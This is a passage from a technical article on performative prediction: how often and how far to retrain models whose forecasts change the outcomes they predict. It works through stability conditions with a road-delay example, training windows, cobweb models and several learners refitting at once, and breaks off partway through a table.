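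This second result is consistent with the road with b = −3, where ρ is 3 and quarter updates settle at once, because ρ ignores the sign of the feedback. A guarantee for every problem with ρ = 3 would also have to cover b = +3, where no positive step works. An operator who knows that b is negative can therefore use schedules for which the general theory can give no guarantee.

The proof also uses a very conservative step size, about 0.06 for the road when |b| = 0.8. At that step size, cutting an error to a tenth of its size would take 20 updates if b = −0.8 and about 190 if b = 0.8. Full refitting would take 11 rounds in either case.

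### Deploying after every step or after many

So far each update has used the average outcome of a whole deployment. In practice data arrive one case at a time, and the operator can update the model after each case without deploying the result. Only deployed updates change people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call an update private while it stays offline and public once the operator deploys it.

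Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues compare two schedules. Under greedy deploy, the operator takes one gradient step after each observation and publishes the new model immediately, which for a traffic app would mean a new forecast after every trip. Under lazy deploy, the operator takes many steps on data from the same deployment, perhaps over several days of varied traffic, before publishing. The number of steps for the k-th deployment grows in proportion to k^α, so lazy deploy increasingly resembles full refitting.

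Both schedules reach the stable point when ρ is below one, but they use different amounts of data and different numbers of deployments. Let δ be the target expected squared distance from the stable point. Ignoring constants, greedy deploy needs 1/δ observations and equally many deployments, while lazy deploy needs about 1/δ^((1+α)/α) observations and 1/δ^(1/α) deployments. With δ = 0.01 and α = 2, greedy deploy needs 100 observations and 100 deployments, while lazy deploy needs 1,000 observations and 10 deployments. Lazy deploy is the better choice when data are easy to collect and each release takes a lot of engineering work or requires people to adapt to a new model.

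The researchers tested greedy deploy and lazy deploy on a simulated outcome with a mean of 10 + bf, for positive values of b up to 0.9. Greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. Near b = 1, each small public step makes little progress towards the stable point, whereas private steps approach the current best fit at a speed that doesn't depend on b. In the simulated lending market, greedy deploy was also better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deploy was much better at ε = 100, which is far outside the range that the theory covers.

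The advice to use lazy deploy for strong feedback does not apply to strongly self-negating feedback, which the synthetic experiment did not include. At b = −3, lazy deploy approaches full refitting, which makes the swings grow. Greedy deploy's steps shrink over time, so they eventually fall below the limit of 0.5 and the loop settles.

### A test with simulated bond dealers

Nagarajan and Ashok tested how far to update the model in their simulated bond market with self-negating feedback. Each time the dealer retrained the model, it started from the deployed spread and took K gradient steps towards the most profitable spread before the next deployment. K is the number of steps within one update, not the number of days between updates.

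If each step leaves a fraction c of the remaining distance, K steps leave c^K, so the update covers a fraction h = 1 − c^K. Substituting this and b = −m into the partial-update formula gives the paper's multiplier:

−m + c^K (1 + m)

At K = 0 the multiplier is 1, because nothing changes. As K grows, it approaches −m, the multiplier for a full refit. The researchers chose a market with m = 1.205, where full refits are unstable, and estimated c = 0.661 by fitting the formula to the measurements. With these values, the formula gives the fastest settling at 1.46 steps and the limit of stability at 5.75 steps.

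| Steps per update (K) | Multiplier from the formula | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.064 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.695 in size |
| 8 | −1.12 | 1.541 in size |
| 12 | −1.19 | −4.47 |
| 20 | −1.20 | −4.81 |

The measured multiplier changed sign between one and two steps, and its size passed 1 between five and eight steps, as the formula implies. The individual values fit less well, and the formula fails completely at 12 and 20 steps because it can't give a multiplier below −1.205. Nagarajan and Ashok attribute this to the erratic behaviour of their paired test beyond the stability threshold. The limit of 5.75 is also not an independent prediction, because c came from the same measurements, which used only three random seeds. The result supports stopping an update early in an unstable self-negating market, but a dealer couldn't use the formula to calculate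 how bad a longer update would be.

The two papers use "lazy" in nearly opposite senses. Nagarajan and Ashok use "lazy deployment" to mean taking only a few steps per update, which stabilised their market. The 2020 paper uses "lazy deploy" to mean taking many steps before each release, which would destabilise that market.

### When people respond gradually

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic probably settles within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model treats them. The basic theory leaves out such gradual responses.

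Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to outcomes with memory. In one of their examples, the new data are a mixture of the previous data and the data that the current model would eventually produce. Applied to the average delay, with a fraction k of the remaining response arriving each period, this gives

y(now) = (1 − k) y(before) + k (a + b f)

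Suppose the operator fully refits the model to the latest delay every K periods, where K now counts periods. At each refit the new forecast equals the current delay. K periods later, a fraction (1 − k)^K of the response is still missing, so the multiplier from one refit to the next is

b + (1 − k)^K (1 − b)

The missing response acts like a partial update with h = 1 − (1 − k)^K. The operator refits fully, but to an outcome that has moved only part of the way. With b = −1.5 and k = 0.3, the multiplier depends on the gap as follows:

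| Periods between refits (K) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.64 |
| 4 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.08 |
| Very many | −1.50 |

The loop is stable up to K = 4 and unstable from K = 5. An operator who saw swings at K = 4 and decided to retrain less often would make the loop unstable. If each refit used the average delay of the whole deployment instead of the latest delay, the limit would rise to K = 13. Frequent refits are not always enough, because even at K = 1 the loop is unstable if k exceeds 2/(1 − b). The operator then needs partial updates too.

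When b is between 0 and 1, refitting less often takes longer to shrink an error but needs fewer refits. At b = 0.8 and k = 0.3, refitting every period shrinks an error to a tenth of its size in 38 periods, using 38 refits. Refitting every four periods takes 56 periods but only 14 refits. When b is above 1, the loop is unstable however often the model is refitted.

Brown and colleagues compared the same two strategies in a lending simulation. They divided applicants into three equal groups, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. One lender refitted every round, and the other waited three rounds between refits so that every group was responding to the current model. The lender that waited needed fewer refits at the two lower feedback settings, but the lender that refitted every round settled in less time at every setting tested. Accuracy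 was high well before the models settled, except at the strongest feedback setting, where it rose much more slowly for the lender that waited.

The researchers also suspected that waiting would be fairer to the groups that learned about new models late. In the first ten rounds, at the middle setting, the group that learned fastest received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender refitted every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The researchers concluded that neither schedule was clearly fairer.

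Their theorem for this setting guarantees that both strategies settle when ρ is below one. When the same three-group response is applied to the road, the two strategies settle over different ranges of b, which the theorem does not show. If the operator refits every round, the next forecast is a plus b times the average of the last three forecasts, and the loop settles for any b between −3 and 1. If the operator waits for all three groups, the multiplier is b as usual, and the loop settles only for b between −1 and 1.

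Memory can also strengthen feedback. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is

y(now) = 1 + ε y(before) + ε f

The memory term doubles the multiplier for full refits from ε to 2ε, so they settle only when ε is below ½, rather than below 1. At ε = 0.6, refitting every period gives a multiplier of 1.2, and the loop is unstable. An operator who measured the effect of the forecast within a single period would find 0.6 and wrongly expect a stable loop, because each period's outcome also raises the next one. If the forecast stays one unit higher, the outcome eventually rises by 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5 units, so the relevant b is 1.5. A short experiment can badly underestimate b when the response builds up over time.

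In the general case, Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) to be below one, where ε now limits the influence of both the model and the previous data. For squared error, ε must therefore be below ½, and the example shows that the condition cannot be looser. They also note that when past data has too much influence, outcomes can keep alternating even if the operator never changes the model.

A weaker guarantee holds even when the data depend on the full history of deployed models. Farina and Perdomo extend their results on no-regret algorithms to this case, but the guarantee still covers only the average over all rounds.

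### When the data arrive late

A gradual response gives the operator an early, muted version of the effect. Late data are different, because the operator sees nothing of the current forecast's effect and corrects an error that belongs to an earlier one. Suppose each update uses the delays from the deployment before the latest:

f(next) = (1 − h) f + h (a + b f(previous))

Full refits still settle when b is between −1 and 1, but they take twice as long because the odd-numbered and even-numbered forecasts form two separate sequences. For b below −1, the limit on h drops from 2/(1 − b) to 1/|b|. At b = −3, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, or to about 0.23 if the data are two deployments old.

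The quarter update settled in one step with fresh data. With data one deployment old, the same step size makes the forecast swing for about 16 updates before the error shrinks to a tenth of its starting size, and with data two deployments old the swings grow. The best h for data one deployment old is about 0.07, less than a third of the best value for fresh data. A lender who must wait a year to observe defaults should therefore take smaller steps than those calculated from b alone, or hold off updating until the current model's outcomes are in.

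The average delay may not be enough to choose a safe schedule. *Same Mean Lag, Different Stability* (Omelchenko, 2026) analyses two competitors, such as an attacker and a defender in computer security, who keep revising their plans in response to each other. Revisions take effect either continuously or in scheduled partial releases, with an average delay of one time unit in both cases. With identical feedback, disturbances shrank by about 1% per time unit under continuous implementation and grew by about 1% under scheduled releases. This difference is small and matters only near the stability limit. The model also describes competing strategies, not retrained forecasts. Still, the result gives an operator who replaces continuous updating with periodic releases a reason to test the new schedule directly, even if the average delay stays the same.

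### Following a stable point that moves

Small steps make the model fall behind when the outside world is changing. If the stable point rises by g minutes per deployment, a forecast with partial updates eventually trails it by g / [h(1 − b)] minutes. The operator has to balance this lag against noise.

Suppose each refit has random noise with a standard deviation of two minutes, and the stable point rises by one minute per deployment. The table gives the long-run average of the squared distance between the forecast and the stable point.

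| b | Full refit | Half update | Quarter update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 16.6 |
| 0.8 | 36.1 | 105.3 | 402.6 |

Without feedback, full refits and half updates perform about equally well. At b = −0.8, half updates are five times better, because full refits overshoot and amplify the noise. At b = 0.8, even full refits respond too weakly to the movement, and smaller updates make the lag much worse.

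Lee and Zrnic show that in partially performative prediction, the stable point moves more when the share α of outside data is large and when the outside source changes quickly. In the road example, a one-minute change in the outside source moves the stable point by α / [1 − (1 − α)b] minutes. If α is a quarter, that is 0.13 minutes at b = −1.2 and 0.63 minutes at b = 0.8. Self-fulfilling feedback therefore makes the stable point harder to follow, as well as slowing the model's approach to it.

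In their simulation of 30,000 credit-card customers, a larger share of outside data reduced the extra loss from retraining when the source stayed fixed, because it weakened the feedback. When the researchers redrew the source at random each round, a larger share increased the loss, because the stable point kept moving and each refit was already out of date.

Lee and Zrnic also derive limits on the extra loss under greedy and lazy deploy. For lazy deploy, the part of the limit caused by drift grows in proportion to the total distance the stable point travels, as it does for full refits. Their limit for greedy deploy is much weaker, since it guarantees that the average extra loss will fade only when the stable point's movements themselves die away quickly enough. They don't know whether a better proof could close the gap. But greedy deploy is still likely to follow a moving stable point poorly,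 because it shrinks its steps over time to average out noise and so responds less and less to new data. If the stable point keeps moving at a steady rate, an operator should stop shrinking the steps at some point and keep h fixed.

### Why studies without feedback give different advice

Forecasters have also studied how often to retrain models that do not affect the outcomes they predict. In that research, "stability" usually means that successive forecasts for the same date differ little, not that a feedback loop settles.

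*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten models that each learn from thousands of time series at once, using data that included Walmart sales and the weekly sales of online retailers. The gap between retrainings ranged from one week to a full year, and models with the full-year gap were never retrained during the test. Retraining less often did not make forecasts change more from one version to the next, and sometimes made them change less. Even without any retraining, the average error of point forecasts rose by less than 5%, though estimates of uncertainty were more sensitive to long gaps. Two traditional methods that fit each series separately, however, lost accuracy as retraining became rarer.

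This is good evidence that frequent retraining is often unnecessary when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. It doesn't show that infrequent retraining is safe in a feedback loop, because the recorded sales would have been the same whatever the models forecast. If outcomes respond to the forecast immediately, retraining less often only slows an unstable loop, and if they respond gradually, it can cause the instability.

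Small revisions don't reliably indicate a stable loop either. In the four road examples, the first refit changes the forecast by only one minute at b = 1.2, where the loop diverges, but by nine minutes at b = −0.8, where it settles.

### Schedules for different kinds of response

If b is 1 or more, no schedule in the table below settles the loop, but the operator can hold the forecast fixed or find a way to weaken its influence. When b is below 1, the suitable schedule depends on the sign of b and on how outcomes respond.

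| Situation | b below 0 | b between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes respond at once and data are fresh | Use partial updates with h near 1/(1 − b) and always below 2/(1 − b). Longer gaps reduce noise but do not stabilise the loop. | Full refits settle. Smaller steps reduce noise but take longer. |
| Outcomes respond gradually | Refit often. Add partial updates if the forecast still swings. | Refit often to save time, or less often to save refits. |
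| Data are one deployment old | Take smaller steps, with h below 1/\|b\| if b is below −1. | Full refits settle, but take twice as long. |
| The stable point keeps moving | Keep h fixed, usually below 1, and do not let it shrink towards zero. | Use full refits unless the movement is slow compared with the noise. |
| Releases are expensive and data are cheap | Collect more data per release, but still move only part of the way if b is near or below −1. | Use lazy deploy, especially when b is close to 1. |
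| b is known only roughly | Choose h for the most negative plausible value. | Start with full refits, and avoid moving beyond the best fit. |

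## Choosing how much past data to train on

Most of the update rules so far used data from the latest deployment alone. Many operators train on data from several deployments to reduce noise. In a feedback loop, each deployment's data are influenced by a different forecast, some too high and some too low, so pooling them can also cancel part of a swing. However, the model then takes longer to follow changes in the outside world.

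### A window of several deployments

Suppose drivers respond at once and the app forecasts the average delay over the last w deployments. If e is a forecast's distance from the stable point, the delay it produces is b times e from that point, so

e(next) = (b / w) × (the sum of the last w values of e)

This loop settles exactly when b is between −w and 1. If b = −1.5 and the stable point is 20 minutes, an app that refits to only the latest deployment forecasts 25, 12.5, 31.3 and 3.1 minutes, each 1.5 times as far from 20 as the one before. With a window of two deployments, the app forecasts 25, 12.5, 21.9, 24.2, 15.4, 20.3 and 23.2 minutes, and the forecasts eventually settle at 20.

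The limits come from looking for solutions in which each refit multiplies the distance by the same factor x:

x^w = (b / w)(x^(w−1) + … + x + 1)

This equation has w roots. Some are complex numbers, which represent swings. The loop settles if every root has an absolute value below one, and the root with the largest absolute value determines how fast it settles.

The upper limit does not depend on w. At x = 1 the right-hand side equals b, so it exceeds the left-hand side if b is above 1. For large x the left-hand side is greater, so the two sides must be equal at some x above 1. Averaging cannot help when all the past errors lie on the same side of the stable point. Other fixed weights that add up to one cannot help either, even if some are negative, because the right-hand side at x = 1 is still b.

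The average of past distances is never larger than the largest of them, and multiplying it by b shrinks it if b lies between −1 and 1. The lower limit comes from the product of the roots, which has size |b|/w. If b is −w or less, at least one root has size one or more, so the loop does not settle.

It remains to show that the loop does settle all the way down to −w. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad, in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, prove this for the cobweb model, an old economic model of farm prices. Farmers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price, so b is negative. The proof multiplies the equation by x − 1 and writes β for |b|/w, which gives

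x^w (x − (1 − β)) = β

If |x| > 1, the absolute value of the bracket would be above β, and the left-hand side would be too large to equal the right. If |x| = 1, the two sides could be equal only at x = 1, a root that the multiplication introduced.

| Deployments in the window (w) | Values of b that settle | Largest root at b = −1.5 | Largest root at b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
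| 2 | −2 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −3 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −4 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

At b = −1.5, a window of three deployments shrinks an error fastest, to a tenth of its size in about 12 refits, compared with about 23 for a window of ten. At b = 0.8, each deployment added to the window makes errors shrink more slowly, and the same reduction takes 11 refits at w = 1 but about 58 at w = 10. When b is above 1, a long window slows the error's growth without stopping it, which makes the instability harder to notice. At b = 1.2, the error grows by 20% per refit at w = 1 and by about 3.5% at w = 10.

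### The cost when the outside world changes

If the stable point rises by g minutes per deployment, the forecast eventually trails it by g(w + 1) / [2(1 − b)] minutes. A longer window therefore increases the lag while it reduces noise. If each deployment's average delay has an independent random error with variance s², the long-run variance of the forecast is

v = s² / [(1 − b)(w + b)]

The next table shows the long-run average squared distance between the forecast and the stable point when both effects are present. The stable point rises by one minute per deployment, and the noise has a standard deviation of two minutes.

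| w | b = −1.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstable | 5.0 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 105.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 160.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 30.7 | 758.1 |

A training window somewhat longer than the minimum needed for stability works best when feedback is strongly self-negating. If feedback is self-fulfilling and the world is changing steadily, even extending the window from one deployment to two makes the forecast much worse.

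A window of w deployments has the same stable range, lag and long-run noise as a partial update with h = 2/(w + 1), but it can take much longer to correct an error. At b = −1.5, a half update leaves a quarter of the error each time, while the equivalent window of three deployments leaves about 82%. The partial update is therefore usually the better choice when b is negative and either method is available.

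### Count deployments, not days

Teams usually define their training data by date, for example as the last 90 days. Those 90 days contain about 13 deployments with weekly refits, three with monthly refits and one with quarterly refits. At b = −1.5, the weekly and monthly loops settle but the quarterly loop diverges, although all three use the same amount of data. A team that moved from monthly to quarterly refits and kept its 90-day rule would therefore make a stable loop unstable.

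Like longer gaps between refits, more days of data from a single deployment reduce noise but do not stabilise the loop. To count the deployments in a training set, an operator has to know which model version was in use when each record was made.

Stability also depends on the share of data from each deployment. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad derive the exact stability condition for two deployments with unequal weights. If the newer one always supplies two thirds of the data, the loop is stable for b down to −3, the widest range possible with two deployments. If it supplies only one third, the limit is −1.5.

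Averaging over a window of past data stabilizes retraining less when the data arrive late. In the cobweb model, late data correspond to a crop that takes longer to grow, and Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad find that with a longer delay, each extra period in the average widens the stable range by less. If the newest usable data are one deployment old, solving their equation gives stability limits on b of −1, −1.24, −1.5 and −1.78 for windows of one to four deployments. At b = −1.5, the operator would need a window of four deployments instead of the two that are enough without the delay.

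### Training on the whole history

The window can also grow with every refit. *Memory, Market Stability and the Nonlinear Cobweb Theorem* (Gaffney and Pearce, 2004) describes J. A. Carlson's 1968 result that the linear cobweb model settles if producers expect the average of all past prices, no matter how strongly supply responds to price. Carlson's only condition is that the demand curve has a lower gradient than the supply curve, which is equivalent to b < 1 when demand falls as the price rises.

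After n deployments, the average of all past delays moves the forecast by 1/n of the gap between the latest delay and the forecast. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by

1 − (1 − b)/n

No matter how negative b is, this factor eventually lies between 0 and 1. The distance then shrinks to zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

"Always stable" describes only the long run. At b = −10, the first five factors are −10, −4.5, −2.7, −1.75 and −1.2, so an initial error of one minute would grow to 252 minutes before it began to shrink. An operator can avoid these early swings by giving the first forecast as much weight as, say, 50 deployments.

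When feedback is self-fulfilling, training on the whole history corrects errors slowly. At b = 0.8, shrinking an error to a tenth of its size takes about 47,000 refits on the whole history, compared with 11 on data from only the latest deployment. This is because old outcomes contain the effects of old forecasts, and the average gives them as much weight as new ones.

Gaffney and Pearce show that equal weighting is not essential. Each refit can instead move the forecast a fraction of the way to its newly fitted value, with the fraction changing over time. Under mild conditions on the supply and demand curves, the forecast converges to the stable point for any strength of self-negating feedback if the fractions shrink to zero and their sum is infinite. The shrinking fractions eventually prevent overshooting, and the infinite sum ensures that the forecast doesn't stop short. To speed up convergence,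 they suggest fractions that shrink more slowly than 1/n. With 1/√n, the number of refits needed at b = 0.8 falls from 47,000 to about 40.

Carlson also tried weights that favour old prices, which break the second condition. Suppose b is −0.8 and each deployment's data count half as much as the previous deployment's. The road forecasts are then 25, 16, 18.4 and 18.8 minutes, and they settle at about 19.1, while the actual delay stays at about 20.7. The new data have too little weight to correct the remaining error. An operator could easily mistake the settled forecast for the stable point. The same can happen when a team adds ever smaller amounts of new data to a large archive.

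The same condition, b < 1, lets a very small partial update reduce the error. It is also central to the economics of adaptive learning, which studies people who forecast by fitting models to past data. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja set out the theory in *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001).

If the weight on new data shrinks with each retraining, the forecast can converge to the stable point despite noise, as it does under greedy deploy, but it gradually stops following outside changes. With a fixed weight, the forecast keeps following those changes, but noise prevents it from settling at the stable point. The fixed weight must also stay within the limit on h for partial updates.

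### Models trained on their own text

Language models now produce some of the text that later models train on. Hardt analyses this loop as retraining on a mixture of fresh and generated data. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the preceding text. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model reproduces the probabilities in the training set.

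Suppose first that each training set replaces the last one. A share λ of the data comes from the latest model, and the rest comes from a fresh source that never changes. The difference between the model's probabilities and those of the fresh source is multiplied by λ each round, so this is self-fulfilling feedback with b equal to λ. If 10% of the data are fresh, λ is 0.9, and the difference falls to about a tenth of its initial size in 22 rounds.

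Now suppose the developer keeps everything, and each round adds r units of fresh text and g units of generated text to the pool. Hardt proves that the difference after t rounds then shrinks only in proportion to

t^(−r/(r + g))

This is Carlson's rule with a positive b. The newest text makes up about 1/t of the pool, and b is g/(r + g), the generated share of each addition. If the first pool is as large as one round's additions, reducing the difference to a tenth would take more than ten billion rounds with a fresh share of 10%. With a fresh share of 50%, it would take about 130 rounds, compared with four under replacement.

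These rates, which strongly favor replacement, leave out sampling noise. Suppose there is no fresh text and the model estimates a single average from batches of equal size, each with sampling variance s². Under replacement, every round adds s² to the variance, so it grows by 100s² over 100 rounds. If the developer keeps all the batches, round n moves the average by only about 1/n of its sampling error, so the added variance stays below 0.65s² however many rounds follow. Keeping old text therefore limits the buildup of random errors, but the first model's influence lasts longer than it would under replacement.

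Hardt's calculation shows no deterioration when all the text is generated, because retraining on unlimited data leaves the model unchanged. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained repeatedly on generated text could no longer produce as wide a range of text, and other work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised repeated training.

Under replacement, the share of fresh text can fall over time as long as the shares sum to infinity, which is Gaffney and Pearce's second condition again. A share proportional to 1/t meets this condition, but one proportional to 1/t² does not. The fresh text must be free of the model's influence, so new web pages written by earlier models do not count.

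### Older snapshots in larger models

Khorsandi and colleagues extend the use of past data to models with many parameters. They call the data from one deployment a snapshot and refit each model to a weighted mixture of snapshots. If the weights add to one, retraining on the mixture has the same stable points as ordinary retraining, because every snapshot has the same distribution at a stable point.

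Their main theorem states that retraining on an equal mixture of the last two snapshots is guaranteed to settle if √ε M/γ, a ratio similar to ρ, is below 2/√3, or about 1.155. The limit for ordinary retraining is 1. In the ratio, ε measures the sensitivity of the data with the chi-squared divergence, M is the largest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is the loss's curvature.

This seems to conflict with the scalar result, in which no window helps when b is above 1. As a test, suppose the outcome is always +100 or −100, forecasts must lie between −2 and 2, and the average outcome is 1.1 times the forecast, so b is 1.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the ratio is about 1.12 and the theorem applies. Yet a forecast that starts slightly above zero drifts upwards until it reaches 2, whether the model trains on one snapshot or two.

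The theorem's assumptions remove the formal contradiction by confining the model to a bounded set. Within that set, a forecast of 2 counts as stable because it is the best permitted fit to an average outcome of 2.2. But ordinary retraining also ends up at a forecast of 2, so the older snapshot provides no benefit. The paper's hard case for ordinary retraining is also self-fulfilling, and the model in it stays at the edge of its permitted set when the ratio is above 1.

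The proof also contains an arithmetic error, and correcting it removes the improvement. The proof limits how much a mixture of n snapshots can change from one refit to the next. One term in this limit is the squared distance between models n refits apart, multiplied by 1/n³. That squared distance can be n² times the largest squared distance between consecutive models, so the term's factor should be 1/n, but the paper has 1/n². For two snapshots, this makes the term ½ instead of ¼. Adding the other term, ½, gives 1 instead of ¾, so the factor √3/2 in the theorem becomes 1 and the threshold falls from 1.155 to 1.

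Older snapshots can still help when feedback is self-negating. If the average outcome in the test case is −1.1 times the forecast, ordinary retraining ends up alternating between −2 and 2, while training on an equal mixture of two snapshots settles at zero. The general guarantee cannot reflect this benefit because its ratio, like ρ, does not depend on the sign of b.

The paper also proves that, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, there are problems for which no mixture of snapshots can shrink the error to less than about ρ/2 of its previous value with each refit. If ρ is 0.8, that limit is about 40%.

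The experiments compared windows of one, two and four snapshots, the latest half of the history, and all of it. In a simulated lending market, applicants with a high predicted risk of default were more likely to have some of their features redrawn at random. The researchers measured how much a model's loss changed when the data responded to its deployment. Over 500 runs of 50 refits each, using two snapshots instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and lengthening the window further brought progressively smaller reductions. Longer windows also reduced the swings in the loss, but sometimes gave a higher loss before the model settled.

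In a second simulation, two ride-hailing firms set prices in 11 parts of Boston. Longer windows also mostly reduced the change in loss, but they did worse at first because the early data came from randomly chosen prices.

These results support using older data to stabilise a feedback loop, with two reservations. First, measuring stability by the change in loss at each refit favours long windows, because a model that moves less usually produces a smaller change even if it is still far from the stable point, although in the lending simulation all the windows ended with nearly the same loss. Second, the simulations had no outside trend, so old data never became out of date.

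### When a calm loop teaches the model nothing

An app that only averages past delays is more stable with a longer window when b is negative. But an app that estimates how drivers respond needs forecasts that vary, and they vary very little when the loop is stable.

Suppose the operator fits a straight line to the last ten pairs of forecasts and delays, then deploys the forecast that the line predicts will come true. Suppose also that the delays have random noise with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of three minutes, the standard error of the estimated slope, b, is about 0.2. Once the forecasts have settled and their standard deviation is only 0.2 minutes, the standard error is about 3.2, so the estimate of b is almost entirely noise.

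Suppose the true b is −0.8, the recent forecasts were all close to 20 minutes, and the delays averaged 20.5. With the right slope, the operator would forecast 20.3. But if noise makes the estimated slope 0.95, the fitted line predicts that a forecast of 30 will come true. The operator deploys that forecast, drivers stay away, and the delay is 12 minutes.

That mistake helps the next fit by adding a forecast far from the others, so the estimated slope is close to −0.8 again and the loop settles. Ten deployments later, the mistake drops out of the window, and the operator is again estimating a slope from forecasts that barely differ. Engineers who design adaptive controllers, which re-estimate their own settings while running, call such outbreaks of instability bursting.

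*Instability and Information* (Patzelt, 2014) finds a similar mechanism in people who balance a virtual stick. Their errors are usually small, but errors many times larger occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution. In Patzelt's model, these large errors occur because the person uses recent observations to rapidly re-estimate how the stick responds. The model reproduces the experimental results in detail. In Patzelt's models of financial markets, traders remove predictable price changes, which makes prices extremely sensitive to disturbances.

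The balancing experiments involve human movement and the market results concern competing traders, so neither shows how often bursts occur in retrained forecasting models. In both cases, though, suppressing fluctuations can make the system more sensitive to unpredictable shocks. The road app's operator can reduce this risk by keeping data from informative old deployments in the training set, continuing to vary the forecast slightly at random, or leaving the estimated slope unchanged when recent forecasts have hardly varied.

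### Memory in leverage cycles

Banks face a version of this problem when they estimate risk from recent price movements. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) models banks that invest partly with borrowed money. A bank's leverage is the size of its investments relative to its own capital. To keep its likely losses within a limit, each bank borrows more when its risk estimate is low and less when it is high.

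The banks estimate risk with a moving average that replaces a fixed fraction of the old estimate each period, so a smaller fraction means a longer memory. In quiet times the estimate falls, the banks borrow more, and their purchases push prices up. A fall in prices then raises both leverage and estimated risk, and the banks sell. Their sales push prices down further and add to the volatility that the estimate measures. In the model, this produces repeated bubbles and crashes even without outside shocks. Aymanns and Farmer contrast their banks with rational investors in an earlier model, who predict volatility correctly and settle at a fixed point.

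A longer memory helps only under some conditions. *When panic makes you blind* (2018) simulates a closely related model with one bank and measures the size of the swings in leverage relative to its average. A longer memory makes the swings smaller when capital rules are strict, but strong swings occur at any memory length when the rules are loose. The window result for the road does not carry over directly, because the road has a fixed b, while the effect of a bank's risk estimate on prices depends on how much the bank has borrowed.

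*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) adds an investor who does not borrow and tends to buy when prices are low. When roughly calibrated to market data, the model produces a slowly growing bubble and a crash every 10 to 15 years. A bank that estimated risk from only the last two or three years would have no data from the previous crash for most of that cycle.

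In their model, Aymanns and colleagues also slow the feedback loop at a different point by making banks adjust more gradually towards the leverage that their risk estimate implies, much like a partial update. This greatly reduces the risk to the modelled financial system.

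## Several separately retrained models acting on one outcome

Drivers on most busy roads use a mix of traffic apps, and each operator refits its own model on delays that all the apps helped to cause. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) uses this situation as an example of several learners sharing one source of data. Refitting one app's model may be safe while rival models stay fixed, but unsafe once their operators refit them too.

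### How stable loops become unstable together

Suppose two apps publish forecasts f₁ and f₂ for the same road, and each has a b of −0.7:

y = 48 − 0.7 f₁ − 0.7 f₂

The stable forecast is 20 minutes for both apps. If the second app's forecast stays at 20, full refits move the first app's from 25 to 16.5, 22.5 and then 18.3 minutes, converging on 20. The second app's forecast also settles if the first app's is held fixed. But if both start at 25 and refit at the same time, their forecasts go to 13, 29.8 and then 6.3 minutes, each 1.4 times as far from 20 as the one before.

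After one refit, the two apps make the same forecast because they have been fitted to the same delays. They then behave like a single app whose b is the sum of theirs. The same holds for any number of apps, so when all the feedback is self-negating, simultaneous full refits settle only if the total influence L is below one. Initial disagreement between the apps does no lasting harm. If one starts at 25 minutes and the other at 15, the delay is 20 minutes and both forecast it correctly after one refit.

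An operator who measures b can miss this. If the first app's operator varies the app's forecasts at random, they measure only that app's effect, −0.7, and full refits look safe. If they divide the second change in the app's forecast (+16.8) by the first (−12), they get −1.4, because the rival's refits contributed to those changes. The second figure determines stability as long as the rival keeps refitting at the same time.

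### New influence and divided influence

Whether the swings grow depends on L, not on the number of apps in itself. Suppose one app has a b of −0.9, and its users then divide evenly among three apps that refit together. Each app now has a b of −0.3, but L is still 0.9, and delays follow the same path as before. If the first app instead keeps its users, and two new apps with as much influence win over drivers who used to ignore forecasts, there are again three apps, but L rises to 2.7 and the swings grow.

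An operator in the first case could also wrongly conclude that the loop has become safer, because its own b has fallen by two thirds since its rivals arrived.

### A matrix of who affects whom

A single sum is no longer enough when the learners forecast different outcomes that affect one another. For such cases, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, introduce the reflexivity matrix, Γ. The entry in row i and column j limits how far a one-unit change in learner j's deployed model can move learner i's best fit:

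Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / γᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how much the slope of learner i's average loss changes per unit change in learner j's model, and γᵢ is the curvature of learner i's loss. Each pair of learners has its own ratio aᵢⱼ/γᵢ, which with a single learner is the ratio εβ/γ from Perdomo and colleagues' theorem.

The proof extends the argument for one learner. Let dⱼ be the distance of learner j's model from its stable value. When all the learners refit, learner i's new distance is at most

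Γᵢ₁d₁ + Γᵢ₂d₂ + … + Γᵢₖdₖ

Each further refit multiplies this list of limits by Γ. Repeated multiplication shrinks every list of distances to zero if and only if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. In that case there is exactly one set of stable models, and retraining converges to it from any starting models.

Take two learners with this matrix:

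| | Change in learner 1's model | Change in learner 2's model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on learner 1's best fit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
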